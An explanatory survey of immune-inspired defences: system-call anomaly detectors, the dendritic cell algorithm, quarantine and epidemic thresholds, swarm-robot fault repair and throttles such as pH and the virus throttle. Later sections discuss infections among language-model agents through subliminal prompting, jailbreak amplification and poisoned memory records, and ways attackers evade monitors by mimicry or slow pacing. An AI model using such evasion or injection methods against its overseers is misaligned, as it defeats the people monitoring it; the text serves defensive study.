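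The detector monitors system calls, on the reasoning that a program does nothing until it runs and then does its damage through those calls. For each call, it first records which calls follow at each distance up to a fixed limit, ignoring details such as which file is to be opened. If it later sees a pair of calls that it has not recorded at that distance, it counts a mismatch. In the paper's example, a run of eight calls with a look-ahead of three allows 18 comparisons, and replacing one call with another causes mismatches in four of them (22%).

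The main test used sendmail, a complicated program for delivering email with many known weaknesses. The team sent 112 artificial messages of different kinds through it, producing over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 recorded pairs covered all of this behaviour, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The team then ran attacks on sendmail and a printing program, lpr. These are the results with a window of 11 calls:

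| What the team ran | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary programs, compared with sendmail | 4.7% to 38% |
| Attack that used sendmail to add text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that overflowed sendmail's memory (four runs) | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Attack that used lpr to overwrite a file | 2.2% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.6% and 2.7% |
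| Two mail accounts forwarding to each other in a loop | 2.3% |

Every attack produced some mismatches, but the number of mismatches was a poor measure of harm. The forwarding loop, an innocent mistake, looked more abnormal than the successful attack through the mail alias. A threshold high enough to ignore the loop would have missed that attack.

The experiment could not measure false alarms, because the team had put every kind of normal message into the list before testing. Later recordings of lpr in daily use at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were somewhat reassuring, because new sequences became rare after a while, as they had in the laboratory. However, Forrest and colleagues found only 29% of the sequences in the MIT profile in a profile of the same program at the University of New Mexico. Each site therefore has to learn its own profile and cannot rely on one supplied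 with the software. If an attack or a fault occurs during that learning period, the detector may learn it as normal. Amai and colleagues suspected that this had happened on their tracked robot.

### Attacks that look normal

An attack that produces only normal sequences will get past this kind of detector. The 1996 paper predicted that the method would miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, since the programs then behave as usual, and an intruder who seizes a file in the brief moment before a program restricts access to it. By 2008 the researchers listed attacks of the second kind among those the method had detected, so that prediction was too pessimistic in at least some cases.

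Mimicry attacks do the same thing deliberately, by surrounding the harmful calls with others that have no effect. This resembles the problem of holes, since in both cases the intruder builds something new from familiar pieces. The 1994 paper had already described the equivalent for files, a virus assembled entirely from segments of the program it infects.

Forrest and colleagues argue that mimicry is harder than it sounds. The attacker usually has to get their own code running inside the program, has to fit a longer sequence into it, and has to know what normal looks like on that machine. The MIT and New Mexico profiles differed, so a disguise made for one site might fail at another, but nobody had tested this thoroughly. They concede that attackers had begun to automate the work. They also say that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor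 if it is the only defence.

Some detectors check the details of each request as well as the order of requests, which helps when an attacker keeps the normal order but changes, say, the file that a program opens. In one system, this made monitoring four to ten times slower. Other detectors work out the permitted sequences from the program's code instead of from its past behaviour. They raise no false alarms, because everything that the code allows counts as normal. But they would miss an attack that uses a legitimate part of the code that almost never runs, such as a debugging feature that someone forgot to switch off.

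A commercial product from Sana Security put a separate layer in front of the monitor to stop attackers from inserting code, which most mimicry attacks depend on. This seems the more promising defence because it does not rely on the monitor to detect mimicry, which it does badly.

### Responding to danger

All these detectors treat unfamiliar behaviour as suspicious. A detector based on Polly Matzinger's danger model would look for damage instead, so it should raise fewer false alarms when users install new software or change their habits.

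The best-known attempt to build one is the dendritic cell algorithm. In the body, dendritic cells collect fragments of material from tissue along with chemical signals about the tissue's condition. They then travel to a lymph node, where they show the fragments to T-cells and influence whether the T-cells attack or tolerate them. The algorithm separates suspects from signs of trouble in a similar way:

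1. The designer chooses some measurements of the computer and sorts them into known signs of attack, signs of danger and signs of safety. A burst of network errors might count as danger, and steady traffic as safety.
2. Each artificial cell collects the names of programs that are active while it takes in these signals.
3. The cell adds up the signals, giving each a weight, and stops when the total passes a threshold. The threshold varies between cells, so some watch for longer than others.
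4. If danger outweighs safety, the cell labels everything it collected as dangerous. Otherwise it labels everything as safe.
5. Each program's score is the share of its labels that say dangerous.

The score shows that a program tends to be active when things go wrong, but does not prove that the program caused the problem. For example, a diagnostic tool that starts whenever the network slows down would look harmful. Using cells that collect data for different lengths of time helps to distinguish programs that are sometimes active together, but not those that always are.

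The algorithm can work without learning a list of normal behaviour, but someone must decide in advance which measurements indicate danger. It is unclear whether anyone can define danger for software without already knowing what harm is.

Some kinds of damage are fairly easy to recognise. A server that has stopped answering has a problem whatever the cause. To detect this, a designer needs to know what the system is supposed to do, but not every way of attacking it. The same measurement can mean different things on different machines, though. A sudden rush of visitors might be an attack on a hospital's booking system but real customers on a shop's website. Some harm doesn't disrupt the system at all. A server keeps working normally after its customer list has been copied, so a detector that waits for signs of damage will miss the copying. Even when signs do appear, some of the damage has already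 happened.

Hofmeyr and Forrest faced the same question with LISYS. They wrote that the immune system's real task is to tell harmful non-self from everything else. The second signal that a T-cell needs often comes from damaged tissue, but in LISYS it comes from a human operator, who judges whether there is harm. They hoped to replace the operator with an automatic sign of damage and suggested two. One was a drop in the network's performance, which would reveal an overload but not a theft. The other was a detector of abnormal behaviour on each computer, which would provide useful additional evidence but would still measure how unusual behaviour is, not whether it is harmful.

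There is some evidence that a second signal helps. In a simulation, discarding unconfirmed detectors cut LISYS's false alarms to a third. But the researchers had already sorted the traffic into normal and intrusive, which the operator would have to do on a live network.

### When harm is rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare enough. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and passes 99% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. About 1% of its 10,098 alarms are therefore correct.

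In general, if a share $p$ of actions is harmful, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it flags a share $a$ of harmless actions, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,a}$$

Catching every harmful action would barely change the result, because there are only 100 of them to catch. Reducing false alarms would make a much larger difference. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 harmless action in 10,000.

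LISYS did better than that, with 1.76 false alarms a day from about 25,000 connections, or roughly 7 in 100,000. A detector that judged each connection separately with 99% accuracy would have raised about 250 a day. Most of LISYS's advantage comes from waiting for repeated matches, since attacks tend to produce many odd connections in a short time, while innocent ones are more scattered. But if such a network had one real incident a week, the operator would still face about twelve false alarms for each incident. Waiting also helps a patient attacker, as Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge. Someone who makes few enough odd connections, or spaces them far enough apart, will never reach the threshold.

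A second detector can also help. If it checks only the 10,098 alarms in the example, is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it will confirm 98 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms will be right. This result depends on the detectors' mistakes being independent, and those of the AI judges in Yang's test were not. Another option is to make the response so mild that a false alarm does little harm, for instance by briefly delaying a suspicious system call instead of blocking it.

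The same arithmetic applies to agents that run on language models. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a defence that blocks 1% to 5% of harmless behaviour, the range of Shen and colleagues' ceiling, would block about 100 to 500 harmless actions for every harmful one. This can be hard to see from published accuracy figures, because researchers usually test detectors on collections with plenty of harmful examples. In Yang's test, half of the actions were ones that should be blocked. A safeguard whose alarms were nearly always right in that test could raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

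These agents may also be harder to profile than the programs of the 1990s. Forrest and colleagues say that effective anomaly detection depends on watching something that stays stable in legitimate use and changes under attack. Mail servers suited the method because they repeat a limited set of tasks. Earlier detectors that profiled human users had a reputation for false alarms, because people behave erratically. An agent that takes on whatever task its user describes probably behaves more like a person than a mail server does, and a swarm of robots that changes its behaviour with each new task poses a similar problem. Each tool that an agent calls does a narrower job, so the tools may be easier to profile than the agent's behaviour as a whole. But profiling each tool would not reveal an agent that uses every tool normally to carry out a harmful plan.

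## Isolating a faulty or infected agent

Once a detector has flagged an agent, the most direct response is to isolate it, which means cutting it off from other agents so that its fault or infection cannot spread. An operator can isolate a program by closing its network connections, and a swarm can isolate a robot by ignoring its signals. Isolation does not repair the agent, but it limits the harm until it can be repaired.

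Preventive separation keeps agents apart from the start. For example, Kaspersky advises developers to run each agent in its own sandbox. This needs no detector, so it also works against unforeseen attacks. But agents that cannot exchange information cannot cooperate, even when there is no attack. Quarantine cuts an agent off only after something suggests that it is faulty or infected, so agents can work together freely until then. However, it depends on a detector, which will miss some cases and raise false alarms, and an infected agent may have infected others before the alarm.

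### When an outbreak dies out

The future of an outbreak depends on how many others each infected agent infects on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number. Above 1, the outbreak grows, and below 1, it shrinks and dies out. The value of 1 is the epidemic threshold. In the simplest case,

$$\text{reproduction number} = c \times p \times D$$

where $c$ is the number of healthy agents that an infected agent contacts per hour, $p$ is the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and $D$ is the number of hours before someone cleans or isolates the infected agent.

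In an invented example, an infected agent messages six healthy agents an hour, a quarter of the messages infect the recipient, and the agent stays connected for two hours. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.25 × 2 = 3. One infected agent leads to three more, then nine, and the fifth round adds 243 new infections if enough healthy agents remain. Isolating each infected agent in under 40 minutes would bring the reproduction number below 1. If operators do it after half an hour, the number is 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches four agents on average, including the first, before it dies out.

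Quarantine can stop an outbreak even if some infected agents go undetected, but only up to a limit. Suppose operators isolate detected agents after half an hour, while a share $m$ of infected agents goes undetected and stays connected for the full two hours. The reproduction number is then $0.75(1-m) + 3m$, which is below 1 only if $m$ is below one ninth, or about 11%. Isolating detected agents instantly would raise the limit to one third, so if the detector misses more than that, faster isolation cannot stop the outbreak.

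Preventive separation can lower the reproduction number without any need to detect infected agents. If each agent could contact fewer than two others an hour instead of six, the reproduction number would be below 1 even if infected agents stayed connected for two hours, but the agents would lose more than two thirds of their communication. Another option is to divide the agents into sealed groups. In groups of ten, an infection that starts with one agent can reach at most nine others, however contagious it is.

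An average can hide large differences between agents. If a coordinating agent sends work to 50 others every hour, and a quarter of those messages infect the recipient, operators would have to isolate it within about five minutes to limit it to one infection on average. Attackers can also choose their timing. A malicious program that spends its first hour spreading and does nothing else unusual would get past the 40-minute limit in the example.

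### Testing a model of infection among agents

Shen and colleagues adapt a standard epidemic model to language-model agents. It divides them into susceptible agents ($S$), infected agents ($I$), recovered agents ($R$) and vaccinated agents ($V$), and describes how each group changes over time:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I + \gamma R - \delta V S$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \sigma I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \sigma I - \gamma R$$

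$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \delta V S + \eta \mathcal{H} - \omega V$$

Susceptible agents become infected at the rate $\beta SI$, and infected agents recover at the rate $\sigma I$. Recovered agents lose their resistance at the rate $\gamma R$, for instance because their limited working memory no longer holds the earlier exposure. Contact with vaccinated agents vaccinates susceptible ones at the rate $\delta VS$. New vaccines add $\eta\mathcal{H}$ to the vaccinated group, and fading protection removes $\omega V$ from it.

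In the second equation, infections increase when $\beta S$ is larger than $\sigma$, so the reproduction number is $\beta S/\sigma$. Isolating infected agents sooner has the same effect on spread as raising $\sigma$, although the model has no separate term for isolation. In the invented example, $\beta S$ is 1.5 per hour. Isolating agents after half an hour instead of two hours raises $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 per hour, which again lowers the reproduction number from 3 to 0.75.

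The vaccination terms contain a mistake. Agents only move between groups in this model, so the four equations should add up to zero, but they add up to $\eta\mathcal{H} - \omega V$. New vaccines therefore create agents instead of protecting existing ones, and agents whose protection fades disappear instead of becoming susceptible again. With 100 vaccinated agents, no new vaccines and a fading rate of 10% a day, the population would initially shrink by ten agents a day.

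This understates the danger of fading protection, because the missing agents should become susceptible again and raise $\beta S/\sigma$. Subtracting $\eta\mathcal{H}$ from the first equation and adding $\omega V$ to it would keep the total constant, as long as vaccination stops when no susceptible agents remain.

The description of $\delta$ does not match the equations either. Shen and colleagues define it as the probability that a vaccinated agent blocks an attempted infection, but in the equations it controls how fast susceptible agents become vaccinated. Vaccinated agents never become infected, so the model in effect assumes a perfect vaccine.

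The signal that would trigger extra vaccination has a more practical problem. Shen and colleagues propose an "Ecological Order Coefficient", which is 1 minus the standard deviation of the agents' health scores divided by their mean. When it drops below a critical level, the system produces more vaccine. If half the agents score 1 and the other half 0.2, the coefficient is about 0.33, which could reasonably trigger the response. But if the infection reaches every agent and all of them score 0.2, the standard deviation is zero and the coefficient rises to 1, its maximum. Because the coefficient measures differences between agents, the response could stop just when every agent is infected. Tracking the average health score as well would avoid this.

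An operator cannot use the equations to calculate how quickly to isolate a real agent without measurements of how often agents contact one another and how often a contact passes on a particular attack.

### Infections carried by ordinary messages

Infections can spread among language-model agents without malicious code, because text alone can change what a model does next. Shen and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues on "thought viruses", which spread harmful tendencies from agent to agent through subliminal prompting, where the text influences a model without openly stating what it promotes. They also cite an attack in which agents jointly mislead others with only true statements, selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. In other research they describe, debates between agents amplified jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Shen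 and colleagues give no transmission rates for any of these attacks, so their account does not show whether the attacks would cross the epidemic threshold in a working system.

Isolation is useful against attacks in which every statement is true and harmless by itself, because a filter that looks for false or dangerous statements will not detect them. Closing the connection stops the message whatever it contains, but an operator still needs some reason to suspect the sender before quarantining it.

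Agents can also infect one another through shared memory, which Shen and colleagues count as a route of infection alongside messages. They cite an attack in which three planted memory records controlled an agent's choice of tools more than 70% of the time. Such a record can keep affecting agents that read it long after the agent that wrote it has gone offline. If half of infections in the invented example passed through shared memory, closing only the message channels would reduce the reproduction number from 3 to 1.5, and the outbreak would keep growing.

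An agent that returns from quarantine with poisoned records still in its memory can become infected again at once, so an operator has to clean or replace the memory as well as restart the program. Restarting a container from a clean copy, as TNO's software does, would not help if the agent then reloaded its old memory from somewhere else.

An operator could also spread a cure through the network instead of cutting links. Shen and colleagues propose doing this with vaccines that agents pass to one another. This would preserve cooperation, but it conflicts with isolation because the vaccines travel over the same kind of connections that a quarantine closes. An operator who wants both would need a protected channel that carries vaccines into quarantine without letting anything harmful out.

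### Why a half-working robot can be worse than a dead one

A fault can hold back a whole group even if it doesn't spread. Bjerknes and Winfield demonstrated this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* with ten small wheeled robots, called e-pucks, that had to move together towards an infrared beacon.

Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light was reaching it or another robot was in the way, but not the beacon's direction. The robots steered away from neighbours that came too close. Any robot that had not done so for 2.5 seconds turned towards the swarm's centre, which it estimated from the others' infrared signals. Robots in the beacon's light stayed slightly farther from their neighbours than those in shadow, so the robots at the front tended to move away from those behind them, and the rest followed. The swarm needed at least five working robots to make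 progress.

A robot that has failed completely is only an obstacle in this system. It sends no signals, so the others steer around it and leave it behind. A robot whose motors have failed but whose electronics still work is more harmful, because it still signals that it belongs to the swarm. Its neighbours keep turning back towards it, which holds the swarm in place.

Bjerknes and Winfield tested each kind of failure ten times and measured how long the swarm took to break free. Their baseline is the time the swarm would need to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm.

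| Failure | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no delay | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds |

One dead robot added about a minute to the baseline time, while one with failed motors added more than nine. When two robots had failed motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. The times, measured on real robots, varied widely between runs, but the difference between dead and half-working robots was large.

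A larger swarm might seem safer because it has more spare robots. To test this idea, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard reliability formula for a system that needs at least $k$ of its $N$ parts to work. If robots fail independently and run for an average time $T$ before failing, the probability that enough of them still work at time $t$ is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, q^{\,i}(1-q)^{N-i}, \qquad q = e^{-t/T}$$

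They took $T$ to be eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of failures in 13 other robots. With ten robots and a minimum of five, reliability began to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes.

This first calculation ignores anchoring. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to travel to leave a failed robot behind, so the time it needs to break free grows in proportion to its size. Based on the experiment in which one robot's motors failed, that time is about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield also assumed, based on their trials, that a swarm can free itself as long as no more than 10% of its robots have failed.

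By these figures, a swarm of ten has a failure every 48 minutes on average and needs about 15 minutes to break free. A swarm of 40 has a failure every 12 minutes and needs almost an hour. On average, between four and five robots will fail during that hour, but the swarm can tolerate only four, so its estimated reliability is only about 50%. Making the robots last three times as long would raise the maximum swarm size for 90% reliability from 20 robots to 70.

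The exact sizes are uncertain, since the team tested no swarm larger than ten and assumed that the 10% limit would hold for bigger ones. They have a sounder basis for their broader conclusion that adding robots makes the problem worse if robots fail faster than the swarm can leave them behind. Millard (2016) started from the same concern in a doctoral thesis on how robots can detect faults in one another.

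### How the body walls off an infection

Bjerknes and Winfield suggested that swarms would need something like an immune response to failed members. One possible model is the granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that forms around some infections, including tuberculosis.

Macrophages, one type of scavenger cell in the immune system, swallow bacteria. This normally helps to contain the bacteria, but some survive inside the macrophage, multiply there, and use it to travel through the body. The infected macrophage releases chemokines, chemical signals that attract other macrophages and T-cells. These cells surround the infected ones and separate them from healthy tissue. The T-cells also activate macrophages, making them better at killing the bacteria they contain.

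Ismail (2011), in *Immune-Inspired Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, simulated granuloma formation before designing a version for robots. When T-cells arrived early, the infection stayed small, although some bacteria survived. When they arrived late, the granuloma grew and bacteria escaped from it. As in an epidemic, each delay gives the infection more time to spread. Ismail used the simulation as a source of ideas and did not check it against measurements from real tissue.

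### Walling off and recharging robots

Ismail applied the idea to robots that run low on energy. Such a robot may have too little power to drive its motors but enough to keep signalling, which makes it an anchor. Tests on four real e-pucks supported this assumption, as their lights stayed on for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels stopped.

In the algorithm, a healthy robot plays the part of an uninfected macrophage, a drained robot that of an infected one, and a robot that gives away energy that of a T-cell. Light signals replace the chemokines. The process has six steps:

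1. The robots move towards the beacon as before, and each one monitors its own energy.
2. A robot whose energy falls too low stops and sends a distress signal to others within a set distance.
3. The robots in range exchange their positions and energy levels.
4. The nearest robot with energy to spare offers some. If this is not enough, the drained robot keeps requesting more from others, and if nobody in range can help, it extends the range of its signal.
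5. The donors gather around the drained robot and recharge it. All of them show a green light, which tells the rest of the swarm to treat the group as an obstacle and continue towards the beacon.
6. The recharged robot returns to work and can later become a donor itself.

The green light isolates the drained robot by stopping healthy robots from gathering around it. The number of donors depends on how much energy the drained robot needs, and ranged from one to three in practice.

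Ismail tested the algorithm in a simulation of ten robots. Between one and five of them dropped from 5,000 joules of energy to 500 at the same moment, which left them unable to move. Each case had ten runs of about 1,000 simulated seconds. Ismail compared the algorithm with three alternatives: the original swarm without any repair, a method that sent the nearest healthy robot to recharge each drained one, and a method that always used the three nearest donors.

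With one or two drained robots, the swarm reached the beacon under every method, but it left the drained robots behind unless the method recharged them. With three or more, only the granuloma algorithm got the swarm to the beacon. The swarm took about 850 seconds with three drained robots, 950 with four and 1,000 with five, which was just as the simulation ended.

The other recharging methods failed for different reasons. A single donor had to give up so much energy that it could become the next robot to fail. When three robots were drained, this method left about eight of the ten at the minimum energy level by the end. With three donors, each gave up less energy and only three or four robots fell that low, but the donors got in one another's way while trying to reach the drained robots. The granuloma algorithm kept every robot above the minimum. Its advantage seems to have come largely from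 adjusting the number of donors to the need, although no experiment tested the green light separately.

*An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) is a later journal article on the same line of work as the thesis. The thesis counts a run as successful if the swarm's average distance from the beacon is below 0.5 centimetres. The article gives 5 centimetres but reports mostly the same statistical results, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. In both, the written procedure also sends robots to help when their own energy is too low, the reverse of what the explanation describes. Neither problem changes which method performed best, but both would make the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

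The task was also easier in simulation than in reality. A simulated swarm with two stationary, signalling robots and no repair always reached the beacon, whereas Bjerknes and Winfield saw four failures in ten laboratory runs with two such robots. The simulator left out much of the physics of movement and did not model sensor noise directly. Simulated robots could also transfer power to one another, which the real e-pucks could not do. Timmis and colleagues left a test on physical robots for future work, so the evidence for the complete algorithm comes from simulation.

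As in a granuloma, a distress signal attracts helpers, which separate the affected member from the rest. But the ring of robots serves to keep healthy robots from being drawn in, whereas a granuloma stops bacteria from getting out. The fault in these experiments, an empty battery, cannot spread between robots, so the results provide no evidence that the algorithm would contain a malicious program that can.

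The algorithm could even help an attacker, because it relies on each robot to report its own condition truthfully. That is reasonable when the problem is a low battery, but not when a robot is under hostile control. An infected robot could avoid isolation by staying silent, or send false distress signals that draw healthy robots away from their work and drain their energy. A defence against attack would need evidence from other robots before it isolated a member or sent help.

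Recharging, unlike isolation, can keep up the number of working robots. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that shutting down or abandoning faulty robots stops them from anchoring the swarm but does not replace them, which matters in long tasks that require a minimum number of robots. In the beacon experiment that minimum was five, so a swarm of ten that isolated six robots would stop, even if all six were faulty. Many failures also develop through gradual wear, so *Anticipating Degradation* argues for predicting them and acting before a robot breaks down.

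## Slowing suspicious activity

Isolation prevents a wrongly suspected agent from doing almost anything, so it is hard to justify on weak evidence. Throttling is milder because it limits only how fast an agent can act, so an innocent agent still finishes its work, but later.

The argument for throttles is that a short delay barely affects an innocent program but greatly hinders a fast-spreading one. Few people notice when a web page takes an extra second to open, but a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, depends on speed. A throttle that cuts a worm's attempts from 120 new machines a second to one slows it by over 99%. An operator could so let an unreliable detector act without human approval, as long as it can only cause short delays.

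Suppose that a share $q$ of a detector's alarms is right, that responding to a real attack prevents harm $B$, and that responding to a false alarm costs $C$. Responding automatically is worthwhile when

$$qB > (1-q)\,C$$

In the earlier example of rare harm, 99 of 10,098 alarms were correct, so $B$ would have to be about 100 times as large as $C$. If each of the 9,999 false alarms delayed a harmless action by a second, the delays would total less than three hours, spread over a million actions. However, a milder response can also reduce $B$, because some attacks succeed just as well when they run slowly.

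### Delays that double

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, applied this argument to individual programs. Commercial security products could already kill programs and block whole networks, but administrators could not use these responses widely because a mistake would do too much damage. Somayaji and Forrest instead wanted a computer to constantly make small corrections, as the body does to keep its temperature steady. Biologists call this self-regulation homeostasis, and pH, the Linux extension that Sandia later tried on robots, is named after it.

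pH learns each program's normal sequences of system calls and counts how many of its last 128 calls were anomalous. If that number, $n$, is above zero, pH delays every call the program makes, including the normal ones:

$$\text{delay per call} = b \times 2^{n}$$

Each further anomaly doubles the delay. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, used a base $b$ of 10 milliseconds, which gives these delays:

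| Recent anomalies | Delay per call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 | 0.32 seconds |
| 10 | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 5.5 minutes |
| 20 | 2.9 hours |

The tests in 2000 used a base of 40 milliseconds, so every delay was four times as long.

A single anomaly delays a program by about 2.6 seconds in total before the anomaly drops out of the 128-call window. Ten anomalies take more than 20 minutes to clear, and by then any computer at the other end of a network connection has probably timed out. At 20 anomalies, the program has effectively stopped.

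pH also has a separate rule for programs that launch other programs. An intruder who takes over a program often uses it to start a command shell, which runs whatever commands the intruder types. pH would then compare the shell with the shell's own profile and might find nothing unusual. To prevent this, the first version refused to let a program launch another once it had produced a set number of anomalies. Refusal could make an innocent program fail, so Somayaji later replaced it with a two-day suspension. A user can cancel the suspension, and the program then continues from where it stopped.

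### Which attacks the delays stopped

Somayaji and Forrest tried pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a computer:

- The first used a secret password hidden in a remote-login program. It caused five anomalies across two processes, and the intruder got in over a noticeably slower connection.
- The second overflowed the memory of the same program. It caused four anomalies, and the intruder got a working shell in which every system call took an extra 0.64 seconds.
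- The third exploited a mistake in Linux through the mail program sendmail. One process alone produced 47 anomalies when pH's responses were off. With delays on, the attack stalled for at least two hours, and the researchers counted it as stopped.

Refusing launches stopped both attacks on the login program but made no difference to the sendmail attack, which did not launch a shell directly.

Somayaji's later results follow the same pattern. He lists nine attacks, including these three, and judged pH's response to two of them from recordings instead of live tests. Delays alone stopped two of the nine, and blocking or suspending program launches stopped six others. One of those six was a backdoor in su, a program for switching to the administrator's account. It caused only one anomaly, and the resulting 2.6-second delay was barely noticeable.

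Neither response would have stopped the ninth attack, which used the printing program lpr to overwrite a file. The attack ran lpr 1,001 times, and 999 of those runs produced only two anomalies each. pH accepts a program's new behaviour as normal once it has caused more than 30 anomalies, so that users don't face small delays forever. pH would have delayed the first several print jobs by a few seconds each and then accepted the attack as normal. Somayaji calculated that even a limit of 2,500 would have delayed the attack by less than an hour.

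Most of pH's success therefore came from suspending programs for two days, which is much harsher than the short delay in the original argument. A suspended program can be resumed, but it does nothing until someone resumes it.

### Living with pH

Monitoring alone slowed the system only slightly. With delays switched off, compiling the Linux kernel took about 4% longer, searching the whole file system took about 10% longer, and the game Quake 2 ran as fast as before.

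The delays caused more trouble. Somayaji and Forrest installed pH on their own computers and found that programs with narrow duties, such as logging users in or delivering mail, settled into a stable profile within a day or two. Large programs such as web browsers usually never settled, so pH never delayed them and could not protect them directly. Small clock and battery displays settled too early, and pH then slowed them when someone moved a window. pH could also slow the program that draws the screen, which sometimes froze the user's entire session.

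Somayaji later ran pH on four working machines. People had to cancel a wrong response about two and a half times a day on his own computer and once every five days on a school's web server. But on these machines, pH suspended a launch only after ten anomalies. At least five of the six attacks that launch controls stopped had produced seven anomalies or fewer, so they would have got through at that setting.

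He then lowered the threshold to one anomaly on his own computer. Over about 15 days he had to intervene 23 times, about five of them because of his own experiments. That count may be low partly because pH had a normal profile for only 80 of the 1,467 programs it had seen, so it could not raise false alarms about the other 95%. No real intruder had yet tested pH when he wrote.

### A queue for new contacts

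Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard (HP), proposed a throttle for network connections in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). He had noticed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas an uninfected one contacts new machines less often and keeps returning to those it has used recently.

Twycross and Williamson, in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned the idea into a working program. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and handles each outgoing connection as follows:

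1. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes through at once.
2. If the destination is new and the list has room, the throttle adds it and lets the connection through.
3. If the list is full, the request joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest request, together with any others for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest entry on the list. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the throttle drops the oldest entry to make room for one new contact.
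5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

These limits apply to every machine, infected or not, and the length of the queue serves as a detector. Twycross and Williamson found that ordinary users rarely had more than a handful of requests waiting. A worm that tries $r$ new machines a second adds $r$ requests to the queue each second while the throttle removes one, so the queue fills after roughly

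$$\frac{100}{r-1}\ \text{seconds}$$

For a test worm that tried 20 machines a second, the formula predicts 5.3 seconds. The measured time was 5.4 seconds, and five connections got out before then. The fastest worms filled the queue sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because they sent their requests in bursts. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version for a different network protocol stopped the much faster Slammer worm in 0.02 seconds, before it made any connections.

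The throttle prevents a machine from passing on a worm but not from catching one, so its effect on an outbreak depends on how many machines are throttled. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16 machines and repeated each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines changed that time only slightly. With three quarters throttled, Nimda reached about half the machines in 20 minutes and had not reached them all after 70 minutes. When every machine was throttled, it did not spread.

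This is partly because throttling a share $f$ of similar machines multiplies the reproduction number by $1-f$, if a throttled machine infects no others. An outbreak in which each machine would infect three others keeps growing until more than two thirds of the machines have the throttle. Network traffic fell even when fewer machines had throttles, by about a quarter when a quarter of them did and by about 90% when three quarters did.

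Owners may be reluctant to install a throttle because it mostly protects other people's machines. They would be even more reluctant if it slowed their own work, but early results were encouraging. Researchers who ran the throttle on their own computers reported no problems. In a simulation of traffic recorded on HP's internal network, the throttle delayed only a minority of the traffic and flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. Williamson also designed a version for email, where a virus rapidly sends messages to many different addresses.

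Evidence from commercial use is much weaker. When ITBusiness.ca interviewed Williamson, the throttle was not yet a product. HP later sold it in network switches and servers, but sales alone do not show that it slowed a real outbreak.

### What came from biology

pH owes more to biology than the virus throttle does. Somayaji compared its monitoring to the way T-cells inspect protein fragments on the surface of other cells. Since a computer cannot spare its programs as the body spares cells, he looked for something else it could afford to lose and settled on time.

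Delays were already common in engineering. Somayaji and Forrest point out that login programs slow down repeated attempts to guess a password, and that computers on an Ethernet network wait exponentially longer after their messages collide.

pH is also less like homeostasis than its name suggests. Shivering produces heat, which corrects a fall in body temperature, but delaying a program does not make its next system call normal. The delay only limits how much the program can do until the anomalies drop out of the window or someone steps in.

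Williamson began in robotics and belonged to HP's biologically inspired systems group, according to IT World Canada's *Time to 'throttle' computer viruses*. Yet his throttle consists of a short list, a queue and a timer, which can all be explained without immunology. Twycross and Williamson credit Somayaji and Forrest with an earlier example of a "benign" response, one that does little harm when applied by mistake. Somayaji (2007) later judged that biological metaphors had been more useful for describing malicious software than for building defences, although he included homeostasis among the ideas that had inspired promising work.

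### When slowing down is not enough

A patient attacker can stay within either throttle's limits. A worm that tries one new machine a second never fills Williamson's queue and can still try 86,400 machines a day. Slammer infected an estimated 75,000 machines in half an hour, with each copy making about 850 attempts a second. At one attempt a second, with nothing else changed, the same spread would have taken almost 18 days. That would give people time to repair their machines, but the outbreak would end only if they did so fast enough. A worm could also spread at full speed to the five machines on the list.

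If an intruder spaces anomalies more than 128 calls apart, pH never delays a call by more than 0.02 seconds. Those anomalies also count towards the limit of 30, after which pH treats the behaviour as normal.

Some legitimate machines trigger a throttle as a worm would. A mail server that contacts ten new machines a second would fill the queue in about 11 seconds, and the throttle would then block all its connections, making a false alarm much more disruptive than a mild delay. The operator could give the server a higher limit, but a worm on that server could then use it too. Attackers can also provoke delays on purpose. Somayaji describes an attacker who sends a web server harmless but strange messages until the frustrated administrator switches pH off, and then carries out the real attack.

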